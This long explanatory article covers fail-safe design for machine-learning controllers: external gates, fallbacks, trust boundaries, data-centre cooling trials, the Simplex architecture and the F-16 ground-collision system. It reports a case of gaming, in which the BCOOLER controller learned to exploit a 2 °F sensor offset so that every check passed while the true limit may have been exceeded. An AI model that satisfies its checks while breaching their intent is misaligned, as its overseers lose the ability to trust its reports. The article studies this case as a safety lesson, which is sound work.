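# Keeping automated machine-learning decisions inside a trusted space: fail-safe design for high-impact model outputs

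## What it means to confine a model's decisions

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Many systems now act on a model's output without a person checking it first, for example to turn down a cooling fan, deliver a dose from a pump or brake a car. Confining the model's decisions means letting the system take only actions that people have approved in advance for the current situation. The model can still produce any output, because the limits apply to what the system does with it.

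Confining a model's decisions is an idea from safety engineering. Engineers in fields such as railway signalling and aircraft design assume that parts will fail, and they design the whole system so that a failed part hurts nobody. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learned parts, illustrates this with safety engineer Nancy Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas when the pressure gets too high protects people even if the walls are thin. Making a model more accurate is like thickening the walls, whereas confining its decisions is like adding the valve, because it limits the harm when the model is wrong.

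### The parts and their names

The design has four parts. The model produces a proposal, an output the system has not yet acted on. A gate outside the model compares the proposal with limits and admits, changes or rejects it. An actuator carries out whatever the gate lets through. It may be a valve, a motor or, in a purely digital system, a program that sends payments. A fallback takes over when the gate rejects a proposal or the model fails. It may be a simpler controller, a fixed rule, a person or a plain stop.

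Different fields call the gate a monitor, decision module, shield, or guardrail. Kaestner and Vasilescu (2025) call it a guardrail in *Machine Learning in Production*, a course at Carnegie Mellon University. A guardrail processes a prediction before the system acts on it, for instance by cutting it off at a safe threshold. Runtime assurance is the engineering term for keeping an unproven component safe by checking and overriding it while it runs, instead of proving it safe beforehand.

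The gate's limits define the trusted decision space, which is the set of actions that people have approved in advance for a given situation, whatever the model proposes. The set depends on the situation, so a speed of 50 km/h may be inside it on a dry road and outside it on ice. Let *s* be the present situation and *A(s)* the set of actions approved for it. If the model proposes an action *a* that belongs to *A(s)*, the gate allows it. Otherwise, the gate substitutes another action from *A(s)* or switches to the fallback.

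A trust boundary is a line in a system where data and commands are treated as unreliable until they have been checked. The gate sits on the boundary between the model and the actuator. Most systems need another boundary in front of the model, because a false sensor reading can cause a model that works correctly to produce a bad proposal. *Apply Layered Guardrails to ML System Behaviour*, from a catalogue of engineering practices, recommends checks on both sides of the model and a time limit on every call to it, so that a model that returns nothing also counts as a failure.

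What the fallback should do depends on whether the system has a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing serious harm. A train's safe state is usually standing still. A system is fail-safe if its failures lead to a safe state. For example, air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so a split brake line stops the train. An aircraft in mid-flight cannot stop safely, so it has to be fail-operational, meaning it keeps working after a failure, perhaps at reduced performance. In such a system, the fallback must take over while the system is still in a recoverable state, one from which the fallback can keep it safe.

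*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) is an early account of how these ideas apply to learned models. It begins with four strategies from older branches of engineering. Designers can exclude a hazard, for example by filling an airship with a gas other than hydrogen. They can keep a safety reserve, which is the ratio (the safety factor) or difference (the safety margin) between the load a structure can bear and the load its designers planned for. They can also make the system fail safely, or rely on procedures such as audits and training.

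For a model, the load is uncertainty about how far the world will differ from the training data. Varshney and Alemzadeh write *θ* for this difference, *R(h, θ)* for the expected loss of a model *h* under it, and *R\*(θ)* for the expected loss of the best model that could be built knowing *θ*. In a model with a safety reserve, the largest value of *R(h, θ)/R\*(θ)*, or of *R(h, θ) − R\*(θ)*, is small across all values of *θ* under consideration.

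Their main form of failing safely was the reject option, in which the model outputs a rejection when it cannot give a reliable prediction, and a person decides instead. They also noted that the usual measure of a model's confidence means little in regions with few or no training examples, and that a person needs time to decide. For decisions made in milliseconds, they wrote, only something like a train's dead man's switch, which stops the train when the driver lets go, would work. Both limits are reasons to put safeguards outside the model.

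### Why testing the model is not enough

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, explains why testing alone does not make a model good enough to act unchecked in safety-critical systems, those whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), the committee's chair, George Pappas, says that people in machine learning "may be happy with a performance of 95 or 97 percent". Safety engineers want an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

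The committee's figure of 97.0 percent is for accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test in which a program names the object in a photograph. The committee credits the figure to Tan and Le (2019), but *EfficientNet* reports 84.3 percent accuracy for its best network's first guess. The 97.0 percent is probably the share of photographs for which the right name was among the network's top five guesses. Still, even an error rate of 3 percent is 30 million times as high as one in a billion.

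In aviation, one in a billion is a rate per hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the goal was fewer than one accident from aircraft systems in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Assuming a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may occur at a rate of no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour. A share of photographs and a rate per hour are different quantities, so the comparison is rough. Most wrong labels hurt nobody, but a controller that decides once a second makes 3,600 decisions an hour. If every error could kill, it would need an error rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹³ per decision to meet the aviation target.

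No practical test could show that a model's failure rate is as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. If a system runs for *n* hours without a failure, its testers can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour (because e⁻³ is roughly 0.05). Showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ would therefore take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on a single machine, and the count would restart whenever the model was retrained.

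All of this assumes that conditions in use will resemble those in testing, and often they do not. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital and then used at a hospital with a very different mix of patients. A model can also learn to rely on irrelevant features, as did one system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. A detector for unfamiliar inputs helps, but a network learns only the features its training task required, so the detector can miss a new kind of object that differs from the old ones in some other respect.

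Deliberate manipulation is harder still to handle, because an attacker searches for the rare input on which the model fails. Researchers have put small stickers on a stop sign and made a model read it as a speed limit sign. On RobustBench, a test of resistance to such attacks on image recognition, the committee found that researchers had not got much beyond 70 percent accuracy. Its survey ends in 2024 and models have improved quickly since, but the argument would hold even if they became far more accurate, because a model that is right 99.99 percent of the time still errs once in ten thousand decisions. The committee concluded that engineers must design systems that reach the required failure rate even though the learned component cannot.

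### Why the gate must be independent of the model

A system can be safer than its model if a gate blocks the model's dangerous proposals. Suppose the model makes a dangerous proposal once in 1,000 decisions, and the gate misses one in 10,000 of those proposals. Harm then gets through once in 10 million decisions. But the gate's miss rate must be measured on cases where the model has already failed. If whatever misled the model also misleads the gate, that rate may be close to 100%, and the system will take about one harmful action in 1,000 decisions.

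The gate must not fail for the same reasons as the model. *Use an Independent Verification Layer for ML Outputs*, from the same catalogue as the advice on layered guardrails, rules out shared code, shared weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and shared runtime dependencies. Otherwise a corrupted update or a hostile input could disable both the model and its check. The guide accepts a second, lighter model as the checker, but a plain rule is better wherever it can express the limit, because an engineer can inspect every line of a rule that, for example, compares a number with 2.0. A learned checker also makes errors, as the National Academies point out about learned detectors that decide whether a system is still within its intended operating conditions.

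A gate needs more than separate code to be independent of the model. If it reads the same broken sensor as the model, it will approve the same mistake. It also does no good if the model can reach the actuator by another route or rewrite the limits. *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published with foreign partners in 2023, gives similar advice for protecting against deliberate attacks. It says developers should restrict the actions any AI component can trigger and add external fail-safes if necessary.

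### Ways to draw the space

Designers have several kinds of limit to choose from, and an action must usually satisfy more than one.

- A list of permitted actions. A traffic-light controller may choose among six signal patterns and no others.
- A numerical range, *a*min ≤ *a* ≤ *a*max. A heating controller may set a room to between 16 and 24 °C.
- A limit on the rate of change, |*a*ₜ − *a*ₜ₋₁| ≤ *r*, where *a*ₜ is the action at step *t*. A motor may speed up only so much each second.
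- A condition on the present state. A lift may open its doors only when the car is level with a floor.
- A cumulative budget, under which the total over a period may not exceed a fixed amount. A purchasing program may spend 500 euros a day, however small each order is.

These limits differ in how much information the gate needs, and the ones that describe danger most closely tend to depend on the most equipment. A list or a range requires only the proposed action. A rate limit also requires the previous action, a budget requires a record of the whole period, and a condition on the state requires a working sensor.

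### An invented example: chlorine at a waterworks

The National Academies count water treatment among safety-critical systems. In an invented example with invented numbers, a model at a waterworks sets the chlorine dose for river water every ten minutes. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive, and too much harms people who drink the water. The engineers regard doses above 4.0 milligrams per litre (mg/L) as harmful. They allow doses from 0.5 to 2.0 mg/L, which gives a safety factor of two at the upper end. They also limit each change in dose to 0.2 mg/L per step.

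The dose stands at 1.0 when the model proposes 6.0. The proposal breaks both limits, and the gate has five possible responses.

| Response | What happens at the next step | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clip the proposal | The dose rises to 1.2, the nearest value that meets both limits | A model that keeps proposing 6.0 pushes the dose up to 2.0 |
| Hold the last value | The dose stays at 1.0 | The river changes and the dose does not |
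| Hand over | An older rule, based on the flow of water, sets 1.1 | The rule ignores much of what the model takes into account |
| Ask a person | The dose stays at 1.0 until an operator answers | The answer comes late or is wrong |
| Stop | The pump shuts off and the dose falls to 0 | Untreated water flows to the town |

Clipping leaves a faulty model in control of the dose, even though it seems like the mildest response. If the model proposes 6.0 again and again, the dose climbs to 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8 and reaches the maximum of 2.0 at the fifth step, fifty minutes after the fault began. The gate should therefore clip only once or twice before handing over control. The guide to independent verification similarly recommends that engineers log every failed check and treat a pattern of failures as a sign that the model or its inputs have gone wrong.

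In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies ask operators of industrial equipment to make sure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control. CISA also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, so a waterworks that counts on its operators has to keep them in practice. A system that asks an operator what to do also needs an automatic fallback, because the pump must deliver some dose while the operator decides.

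If a waterworks shuts off only its dosing pump, the dose falls to zero, which is outside the approved range and creates the danger the pump was there to prevent. In the safe state, the pump is off and the outlet is closed, so the town draws on its reservoir. This works only until the stored water runs out. For longer outages, the waterworks has to be fail-operational, meaning that it can keep running safely despite a fault.

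On another day, the dose is again 1.0, but sewage has entered the river upstream. A faulty sensor or an attacker causes the model to propose 0.9, then 0.7, then 0.5. The changes are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, all within the rate limit, and every dose is within the allowed range, so the gate admits all three. Within half an hour, the waterworks is using half as much chlorine on water that needs more of it, and people fall ill. The gate worked as specified, but it can prevent harm only to the extent that its limits account for the causes of that harm. These limits restrict the chlorine dose without taking into account how contaminated the water is.

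Better limits would help, but only partly. A cumulative budget of 0.3 for reductions in any one day would allow doses of 0.9 and 0.7 and reject 0.5, though 0.7 may already be too low. A limit based on the state of the water addresses the danger more directly. When a separate instrument finds too little chlorine left in the treated water, the minimum dose rises to 1.5. This works only if the instrument is reliable and the contamination is of a kind that uses up chlorine. The engineers also have to plan for recovery, because a rate limit that protects people from a bad model also slows a good model's corrections. At 0.2 per step, the dose needs five steps to return from 0.5 to 1.5.

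Every limit has some drawback of this sort. If the model rightly proposes 1.4 during the contamination while the dose is 1.0, the gate cuts the proposal to 1.2. On a quiet day the same cut would be a needless intervention, overriding a proposal that would have done no harm, but during the contamination the cut itself does harm. Tighter limits block more bad proposals but also more good ones, and the engineers have to choose the balance before they know what conditions the model will face.

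### Which decisions call for confinement

Given these drawbacks, confinement makes sense for decisions whose harm is severe, hard to undo, or faster than human review. A bad film recommendation meets none of these conditions. Kaestner and Vasilescu list cases in which being able to undo a decision gives much of the protection a gate would, such as a thermostat setting that the resident can override or a purchase with free returns. Decisions about a town's drinking water can't be undone this way once people have drunk it. Speed matters because people may not notice an error in time to stop it. CISA warns that where AI directly influences a plant's controls, "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". There is less agreement on how severe the harm must be. Varshney and Alemzadeh did not count advertising or spam filters as safety issues because the harm is delayed and hypothetical,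 whereas the textbook chapter *Safety* includes stress, financial loss and pollution. In some fields, such as share trading and industrial plants, official rules specify when limits are compulsory.

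## Data centre cooling: two checks between a model and the plant

A data centre is a building full of computer servers, which turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Chillers (refrigeration machines that cool water), pumps and cooling towers carry the heat outside. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts cooling at 30 to 40 percent of a typical data centre's energy use. The cooling equipment runs to setpoints, which are target values such as a water temperature or a flow rate. A poor setpoint either wastes electricity on excess cooling or lets the servers overheat.

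Servers need cooling whenever they run, so switching the cooling plant off is not a safe fallback. Google instead had conventional rule-based controls, which already ran this kind of plant and could take over from a model at any time.

### From advice to direct control

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had a system that recommended cooling changes, which operators vetted and made themselves. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a group of neural networks that predicted the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy used by the whole building divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could avoid recommending actions that would take the plant outside its operating limits.

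The operators learned from the advice, for example that spreading the cooling load across more machines saved energy. But following it took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether they could get the savings without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the resulting system, in which a model in Google's cloud directly controlled the cooling equipment in several data centres.

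This change removed the human check on each decision, but that check had its own weaknesses. Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018) reports that during a tornado watch at a site in the American Midwest, the system chose settings that the operators found counterintuitive. Closer scrutiny showed that the settings were right for saving energy in those conditions. An operator approving each change might well have refused this one, because people tend to reject what surprises them. A limit on water temperature would have blocked the settings only if they made the water too warm or too cold.

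### One five-minute cycle

The cloud system repeated the same steps every five minutes:

1. It took a snapshot of the cooling plant from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted the energy use and temperatures that would follow from different combinations of settings. There were billions of possible combinations.
3. The system discarded actions that would break the safety constraints, along with those in which it had low confidence.
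4. From the rest, it chose the action with the lowest predicted energy use.
5. It sent that action to the data centre.
6. The local control system compared the action with its own constraints.
7. If the action passed, the equipment carried it out.

The checks in steps 3 and 6 run on different computers and use separate lists of limits. The data centre's operators defined the list in the cloud and also kept control of the operating boundaries at the site.

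### The eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms. Some narrow the model's choice, others check it, and the rest take over from the model.

| Role | Mechanism | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Narrows the choice | Uncertainty estimation | Removes actions in which the system has low confidence |
| Checks | Two-layer verification | Compares each action with the operators' list in the cloud and then with the limits at the site |
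| Checks | Continuous monitoring | Watches for breaches of the safety constraints during operation |
| Checks | Constant communication | Keeps the cloud system and the plant in contact |
| Takes over | Automatic failover | Moves the plant to a neutral state if the AI system breaks a constraint |
| Takes over | Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
| Takes over | Rules and heuristics | Run the plant whenever AI control ends |
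| Takes over | Human override | Lets operators end AI control at any time and outranks any AI action |

Monitoring can catch problems that verification misses, because it tracks what happens in the plant rather than checking only the instruction. For example, a setting can be well within its limits when the local controller approves it and still lead to overheating if a pump fails or the weather changes.

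Gamble and Gao cover constant communication in a single line. It most likely serves to detect a broken connection. Without it, a plant that had lost contact with the cloud could keep following settings chosen for conditions that had since changed.

Smooth transfer matters because the model and the rules may use very different settings. Suppose the model has been running the cooling towers hard to make water at 60 °F (16 °C), and the rules call for 70 °F (21 °C). If every fan and pump changed speed at once, the sudden change could trip a chiller's protective shut-off. A standard remedy in control engineering is bumpless transfer, in which the incoming controller starts from the present settings and moves gradually to its own. But as with the rate limits in the chlorine example, a gradual change prolongs the danger if the present settings are causing it.

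Human override is more useful when operators can tell what the model is about to do. According to ACR Latinoamérica's *Google uses artificial intelligence to control cooling in data centers*, a data centre manager could watch the system at work, see how confident the algorithm was about the changes it proposed, and step in. Failover was automatic, so the design did not depend on a manager noticing a problem in time. Gamble and Gao offer no proof that the rules could recover the plant from every state the model might leave it in. Designers of aircraft backups try to establish this for their own systems.

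### What the local check protects against

The trust boundary lies between the cloud and the data centre. The local controller treats every instruction from the cloud as unverified, even though the cloud system has already checked it. Gamble and Gao present this as a way to keep the plant within local constraints and leave operators in charge of those constraints. The same arrangement would also limit the damage from an attack on the cloud, though they do not discuss one.

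An attacker who took over the cloud system could delete its list of constraints, turn off the confidence test and send any instruction. The local controller would still reject instructions that broke the site's limits, and the operators could still switch to rule-based control. This protection depends on the cloud system being unable to change the local limits. If one stolen password gave access to both systems, the attacker could remove both checks.

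Even with the local limits intact, the attacker could pick the worst permitted action every five minutes. Overcooling the building would waste electricity, and switching chillers on and off would wear them out unless a local limit restricted how often they switched. The attacker could also hold the plant at the warm end of its range, leaving the operators less time to respond if a pump failed.

False sensor readings could get past both checks if the local controller relied on the same sensors as the cloud model. Both lists also come from the operators, so a hazard they had never thought of would probably be missing from both.

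### The price of caution and the size of the savings

Google restricted the model to a narrower operating range than the plant could have used, accepting smaller savings in return for safety and reliability. It planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Within the narrow range, the improvement over historical performance grew from 12 percent at launch to around 30 percent nine months later. Gamble and Gao credit the increase in training data from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. But a comparison with past performance cannot separate the effect of the data from the effects of weather or equipment changes.

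It would be wrong to conclude that direct control saved less than the 40 percent reported for the advisory system. The 40 percent is a reduction in the energy used for cooling, which Evans and Gao measured by turning the recommendations on and off at a live data centre. The 30 percent is an average across several data centres, measured in kilowatts of power per ton of cooling. (A ton is a rate of heat removal of about 3.5 kilowatts.)

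One of these measures can change without the other. A plant that delivers 1,000 tons of cooling at 0.6 kilowatts per ton draws 600 kilowatts. If the servers produce less heat and the plant delivers only 800 tons, still at 0.6 kilowatts per ton, it draws 480 kilowatts and its energy use falls by 20 percent.

The effect on the whole building is also smaller than 40 percent. Evans and Gao equate the 40 percent to a 15 percent reduction in PUE overhead, the part of the ratio above 1. At a site with a PUE of 1.52, the industry average for 2026, this reduction would lower the PUE to about 1.44. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that Lazic and colleagues criticised the 40 percent claim in 2018 for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

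### A trial in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives a much fuller account of how the limits worked in a later trial. The team tested a system called BCOOLER with Trane Technologies, a provider of building controls. One site was a university plant that cooled several campus buildings, and the other was a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from the results of its actions which ones earn the most reward, and here the reward was low energy use.

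*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies this trial as reinforcement learning but does not classify Google's data centre system that way, because it requires a public primary source for the label. However, Luo and colleagues, many of them from Google and DeepMind, say their core algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres. Both systems predict the effects of many possible actions and discard the unacceptable ones before choosing.

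BCOOLER set 12 values every five minutes, including chiller temperatures, pump flow and the number of cooling towers in use. It had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the sensor readings that followed. For example, a chiller's setpoint might be capped at 42 °F, which the program could guarantee by never generating a higher value. Even with a coarse choice of values, there were about 10 million combinations, which the constraints on actions cut to about 100,000.

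Constraints on later readings were harder to meet, because the program had to predict them. Ten neural networks with the same structure but different random starting points each made a prediction. For an action *a*, let *μ*ₐ be their average prediction of a reading, *σ*ₐ the spread (standard deviation) of their predictions and *u* the upper limit. The program kept the action only if

*μ*ₐ + *ασ*ₐ ≤ *u*,

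where *α*, which sets how cautious the test is, was 1. Suppose the limit on water temperature is 45 °F and the networks predict 44.2 °F on average. With a spread of 0.5 the sum is 44.7, and the action stays in. With a spread of 1.0 the sum is 45.2, and the program discards it. The less the networks agree, the further from the limit the program has to stay.

BCOOLER usually chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5 percent of cases, it tried a promising action whose effect on energy was less certain, to learn from the result. These experiments had to pass the same test on later readings.

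The same networks recommend an action and check whether it is safe, so this test is not independent. If all ten make the same mistake, the spread of their predictions is small and the action passes. The building's own management system provided the outer protection. It ran safety checks and could change an action before passing it to the equipment.

Control could also return to the older rules, known as the Sequence of Operations. The rules applied by default, and BCOOLER could take over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control went back to the rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or produced no action. Trane and the researchers could also switch BCOOLER off whenever its recommendations made them uncomfortable, and then Trane had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume.

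To measure the savings, the researchers alternated daily between BCOOLER and the rules over three months at each site. They left out the two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. BCOOLER used 9 percent less energy at the university and 13 percent less at the mixed-use building. The researchers show results on constraints for only one site, where BCOOLER kept to the constraints on readings about as often as the rules did. Alternating days makes the comparison fairer than one with past performance, especially as the team had tuned the rules before the trial. But the tests took place between seasons, and the savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load.

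### What went wrong with the limits

The limits were difficult to write down. Facility managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every rule in mathematical form. Some of the constraints contradicted each other and left BCOOLER with no permitted action. Others were too tight and blocked actions needlessly. The researchers could find these needless interventions only because they had the old rules as a second controller for comparison. In several cases, the old rules took a step that BCOOLER would also have chosen had its constraints allowed it. The researchers worked with Trane to relax those constraints.

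The networks' predictions also barely changed when the proposed action changed, a fault that ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal. The old rules had made much the same choices every day, so a network trained on their records could predict well from the state of the plant alone, yet be useless for deciding which actions to block. The researchers wrote tests based on known relationships, such as the extra energy that a second chiller uses when the load is low, and trained on data from BCOOLER's own more varied decisions.

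Hand-written rules, rather than the model, set the number of chillers running, because chillers could not switch on or off more than once every two hours and the model had a horizon of only 15 minutes. The model made the faster adjustments.

Faulty sensors caused trouble throughout, and one case shows how they can hide a breached limit. The water temperature at a main sensor was not to exceed 45 °F. A chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the main one, so BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the main reading to exactly 45 °F. Luo and colleagues count this among the improvements BCOOLER discovered, and it did save energy. But if the main sensor was the inaccurate one, the water was at 47 °F and the system was exceeding its limit even though every check passed.

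### Confinement in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems differ in where they put the limits. Zhan and colleagues let a model directly control the air-cooling units of a large commercial data centre. They trained it on the site's past records because experimenting on a live plant is dangerous and, in their view, simulators of server rooms are too inaccurate. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) also describes live experiments as risky, but it reports training in a simulator.

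Zhan and colleagues built the temperature limit into the model's reward. For each sensor in the aisles that supply cold air, the reward falls by an amount proportional to ln(1 + e^(*T* − *ρ*)), where *T* is the temperature and *ρ* the safety threshold. The expression is about 0.007 when the air is five degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 5 when it is five degrees above. The penalty discourages overheating but does not rule it out, because slightly exceeding the threshold could still increase the total reward if it saved enough fan power.

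In 2,000 hours of experiments, the system saved 14 to 21 percent of cooling energy and broke no safety constraint. By the 3/*n* rule, this shows with 95 percent confidence only that violations happen less often than about once every 670 hours, or four weeks.

Checking a model's output seems to work better than relying on penalties for unsafe actions. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, reports that pretraining on examples and then correcting the model's actions led to far fewer temperature violations than shaping the reward did. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes replacing any unsafe action with the nearest permitted one and testing each control policy in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the site, before it reaches the plant. If Zhan and colleagues are right about simulators, a twin will miss some failures, so passing this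 test is no reason to remove the check on individual actions.

*LC-Opt* (2025) describes a slower route to deployment for liquid-cooled supercomputers. Developers first build the model and its guardrails in simulation, then test them with real hardware. Next, the model runs in shadow mode, where it receives live data but only logs its decisions, so operators can compare them with those of the existing controls. Shadow mode does not put the plant at risk, but it cannot show how the plant would have responded to the model's decisions. The plan therefore ends with a gradual introduction into production.

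Designers can also build physical knowledge into the model. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recommends constraints that prevent physically wrong predictions, such as that more heat from the computers will reduce the power needed for cooling. Luo and colleagues tested for similar errors after training, whereas these constraints make them impossible.

Many operators remain wary of direct control. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 800 data centre owners and operators and found the most trust in lower-risk uses of AI, such as analysing sensor data and predicting maintenance needs. Techstrong IT's report on the same survey describes much lower trust in AI that controls equipment settings by itself. The Uptime Institute's 2025 survey found that most operators would not trust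 AI with such settings. These answers do not show how many sites use AI control, but they help explain why a local gate and a switch that operators control still matter.

The switch is useful only if the operators can still run the plant. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) raises concerns, as CISA does, about how AI tools will affect staff, especially as the tools become more involved in operational decisions. Rule-based controls can take over without anyone's help, but eventually a fault will occur that they do not cover.

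## Aircraft: handing control to a proven backup in time

Operators usually have some time to step in when a server room warms up, but an aircraft diving at the ground may have only seconds. Its designers therefore have to work out in advance which situations the backup can recover from, and make sure it takes over while the aircraft is still in one of them.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for this is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. An advanced controller flies the aircraft well, but nobody can prove that it is always safe, so the design adds a baseline controller that performs less well but is simple enough to prove safe. Switching logic, the gate in this design, monitors the aircraft's state and hands control to the baseline controller when the advanced one is about to make the aircraft unsafe.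 Sha called this principle "using simplicity to control complexity", which was also the title of his 2001 article.

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove the same of a faster one. They can still use the fast program if they prevent it from adding, deleting or changing items and then check that its output is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the output is out of order or a timer runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the user always gets a correct result.

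A flight command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. In Sha's solution, the gate checks only whether the baseline controller could still keep the aircraft stable after the command. The gate rejects the command if the controller might be unable to do so, and otherwise allows even a poor command.

Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is complex software written for that aircraft to optimise flight over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. Sha writes that the 777, under its normal controller, should fly within the secondary controller's stability envelope, the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can keep the aircraft stable. That envelope sets the trusted decision space, so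 the normal controller may do anything that keeps the aircraft inside it.

Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify. Faults in the unproven software must not be able to corrupt the baseline controller or the switching logic. The baseline controller must run on time. It must also work correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed could happen, so the proof does not cover faults they left out.

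Deliberate attacks most threaten the first of these properties. An attacker who controls only the advanced controller can send bad commands, which the gate is designed to stop. But if both controllers share a computer, the attacker may be able to disable the baseline controller as well. An attack-resilient Simplex design therefore keeps the trusted parts where the attacker cannot reach them. Sha's group planned to build the baseline controller directly into a programmable chip, so that faults in the operating system could not affect it. As in the data centres, false sensor readings could still cause the gate to make the wrong choice.

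### Recoverable states

The gate has to act while the aircraft can still recover. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate this with a car approaching a wall. The constraint set contains every state in which the car has not hit the wall. The smaller recoverable set, which they call the safe set, contains only the states from which the car can still stop. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles an hour is in the constraint set but outside the safe set, because it cannot brake in time.

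The same reasoning gives a height limit for an aircraft. Suppose it is sinking at *v* = 100 m/s. The backup takes *τ* = 0.5 s to respond and then pulls up with a net upward acceleration of *a* = 20 m/s². Before it levels off, the aircraft loses

*vτ* + *v*²/2*a* = 100 × 0.5 + 100²/(2 × 20) = 50 + 250 = 300 m.

A gate that hands control to the backup when the aircraft is at 200 m acts too late, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. The aircraft falls 50 m before the backup responds, which leaves 150 m for a pull-up that needs 250 m. It hits the ground still sinking at about 63 m/s.

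The minimum height for switching to the backup has to depend on the sink rate. An aircraft sinking at 50 m/s needs only about 88 m, so a fixed minimum of 300 m would cause many needless interventions. At 150 m/s it needs about 640 m, so the same minimum would be too low to prevent a crash. The gate therefore relies on instruments for both height and sink rate. If the instrument shows 90 m/s when the true rate is 100 m/s, the gate calculates a limit of about 250 m and switches 50 m too late. Designers add a buffer to allow for such errors.

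For systems with more variables, engineers often describe a recoverable set with a Lyapunov function. This is a formula that measures how far the system is from its target state, and its value falls for as long as the backup is in control. A common form is

*V*(*x*) = *x*ᵀ*Px* ≤ 1.

Here *x* is a list of deviations from the target, such as errors in speed and pitch, and *x*ᵀ is the same list written as a row. *P* is a table of weights for each deviation and each pair of deviations. With two variables, the states that satisfy the condition fill an ellipse. If the backup takes over inside the ellipse, the system stays inside because *V* cannot rise. The designers only have to choose an ellipse that lies entirely within the safety limits.

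In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a position *x*₁ and a velocity *x*₂ must both stay between −1 and 1. The backup applies an acceleration of −*x*₁ − *x*₂, like a spring with a damper, and the function is *V* = 1.2*x*₁² + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 1.1*x*₂². Under the backup, *V* changes at a rate of −0.2*x*₁² − 2*x*₂², which is never positive.

At position 0.9 and velocity 0, *V* is 0.97, so the backup can keep the system within its limits. At position 0.9 and velocity 0.9, *V* is about 2.03. Position and velocity are both still within their limits, but the system is moving outwards too fast for this backup to stop it before it passes position 1. The test is somewhat too strict. At position 0.95 and velocity 0, *V* is 1.08 and the gate would intervene, though the backup could easily bring the system back from there. The proof assumes that the actuator can deliver any acceleration the backup commands,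 which can be about 1.27 at the edge of this ellipse.

Finding such a formula for an aircraft over uneven ground may be impossible. The gate can instead simulate the backup from the aircraft's current state and check that the predicted path stays within the limits and ends somewhere safe, such as a holding circle. Hobbs and colleagues call this the implicit approach. It works better when the surroundings change, but it needs more computing power in flight, and its predictions are less accurate further ahead.

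Designers also have to decide when the advanced controller gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the state is recoverable, control may pass rapidly back and forth, which wears out actuators. A latched design keeps the backup in control until a separate condition holds, for example until a person has looked into the problem. Filters that adjust a command instead of replacing it avoid the abrupt switch between controllers.

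### Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter is a Simplex system with a human pilot as the unproven controller. The US Air Force has used it since 2014.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed him three times to recover, and a cockpit warning signalled him to pull up, but he could not respond. Auto GCAS then levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

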